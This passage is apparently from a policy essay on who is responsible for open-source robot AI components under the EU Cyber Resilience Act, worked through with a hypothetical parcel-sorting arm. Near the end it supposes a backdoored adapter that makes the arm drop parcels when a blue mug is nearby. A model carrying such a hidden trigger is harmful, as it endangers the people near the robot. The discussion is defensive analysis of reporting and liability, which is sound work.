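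Some people want hubs to do more. A hub could refuse to reissue abandoned account names and could notify everyone who had downloaded a withdrawn model. Both measures are fairly cheap, and neither requires the hub to judge a model's contents. Verifying every publisher's identity is harder to justify. It would exclude some students and hobbyists, and it would not stop verified publishers from uploading bad models by mistake. Small hubs could also afford it less easily than Hugging Face, so even more models might end up there.

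Shared incident reporting also needs to include ordinary failures as well as security incidents. The EU's new platform accepts voluntary reports of near misses, and under the act, reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. But the act is about cybersecurity, so if a policy takes the wrong box because it misreads yellow light, the act probably doesn't require anyone to tell other users of the same base model. A voluntary register of such failures, organised by base model, would help those users, although companies might hesitate to publish their robots' mistakes.

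The most contested idea is to impose extra duties on the most reused components. Supporters argue that carefully checking one popular model protects more robots than checking many obscure ones. But download counts are a poor way to choose these components because automated systems inflate them, and volunteers whose projects became popular would face legal work. Some would stop publishing, and large companies would take over more of the field. This would also hurt researchers, because many of the known attacks and defences for VLAs came from people who could freely download the weights. Hugging Face and its partners made a related argument in *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, which asks lawmakers not to place duties on developers merely for publishing open components.

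It would be better to base responsibility on income. Companies that earn money from robots built on a popular component could pay for its testing and maintenance in proportion to their sales, while its developers remained free to publish. That would direct more money to the people who understand the component without making volunteers liable, though somebody would still have to decide which components to fund.

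### One robot from five publishers

Suppose a small French company starts selling a parcel-sorting arm in January 2028. The arm uses ROS 2, LeRobot, a hobbyist's adapter for recognising parcels, and the policy VLA-JEPA, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The company is the manufacturer of the whole arm, regardless of who wrote its components.

| Publisher and component | Probable position under the Cyber Resilience Act | What the company has to do |
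|---|---|---|
| Open Source Robotics Foundation, ROS 2 | Steward | Turn on SROS2 and supply package updates throughout the support period |
| Hugging Face, LeRobot | Steward, or manufacturer if it makes money from LeRobot | Read the installed server code, repair it if necessary and share the repair |
| VLA-JEPA's developers, policy | Probably no duties, if they publish it for free and don't provide sustained support | Test the weights and keep a second policy ready |
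| Alibaba, Qwen3-VL | Unclear, because of the dispute over weights and Alibaba's other business | Record the ancestry and use a checker from another model family |
| Hobbyist, adapter | No duties | Review the training recordings, or train a replacement |

The company should settle the remaining duties by contract. It needs each warehouse to report suspicious behaviour immediately, keep the arm's logs and ask before installing another adapter. The warehouse needs a staffed telephone line and a promise of security updates until at least January 2033.

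CMS suggests that companies ask themselves who will send a report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Suppose a warehouse calls at that hour because an intruder has used a flaw in the policy server. The company has until 3 a.m. on Monday to send the early warning and until 3 a.m. on Wednesday to send the fuller notification. On Sunday, it should also tell every customer to close the server's port. If it has a fix by Friday, it must submit a final report within the next 14 days, and it must also send the fix to Hugging Face.

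A fault in the adapter is harder to classify. Suppose the arm drops parcels whenever a blue mug is nearby, and stops when the company removes the adapter. The fault could be an accidental result of the training recordings, which the company probably doesn't have to report, or a backdoor that someone is using, which it must report. In the early warning for a severe incident, the company has to say only whether it suspects a malicious act, so it can report before it has proof. In the meantime, it should withdraw the adapter from every arm.

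The hobbyist doesn't have to help, and if a falling parcel injures someone, the company will probably face the claim. The company would therefore do well to pay the hobbyist for the original recordings and train its own adapter before the first sale.
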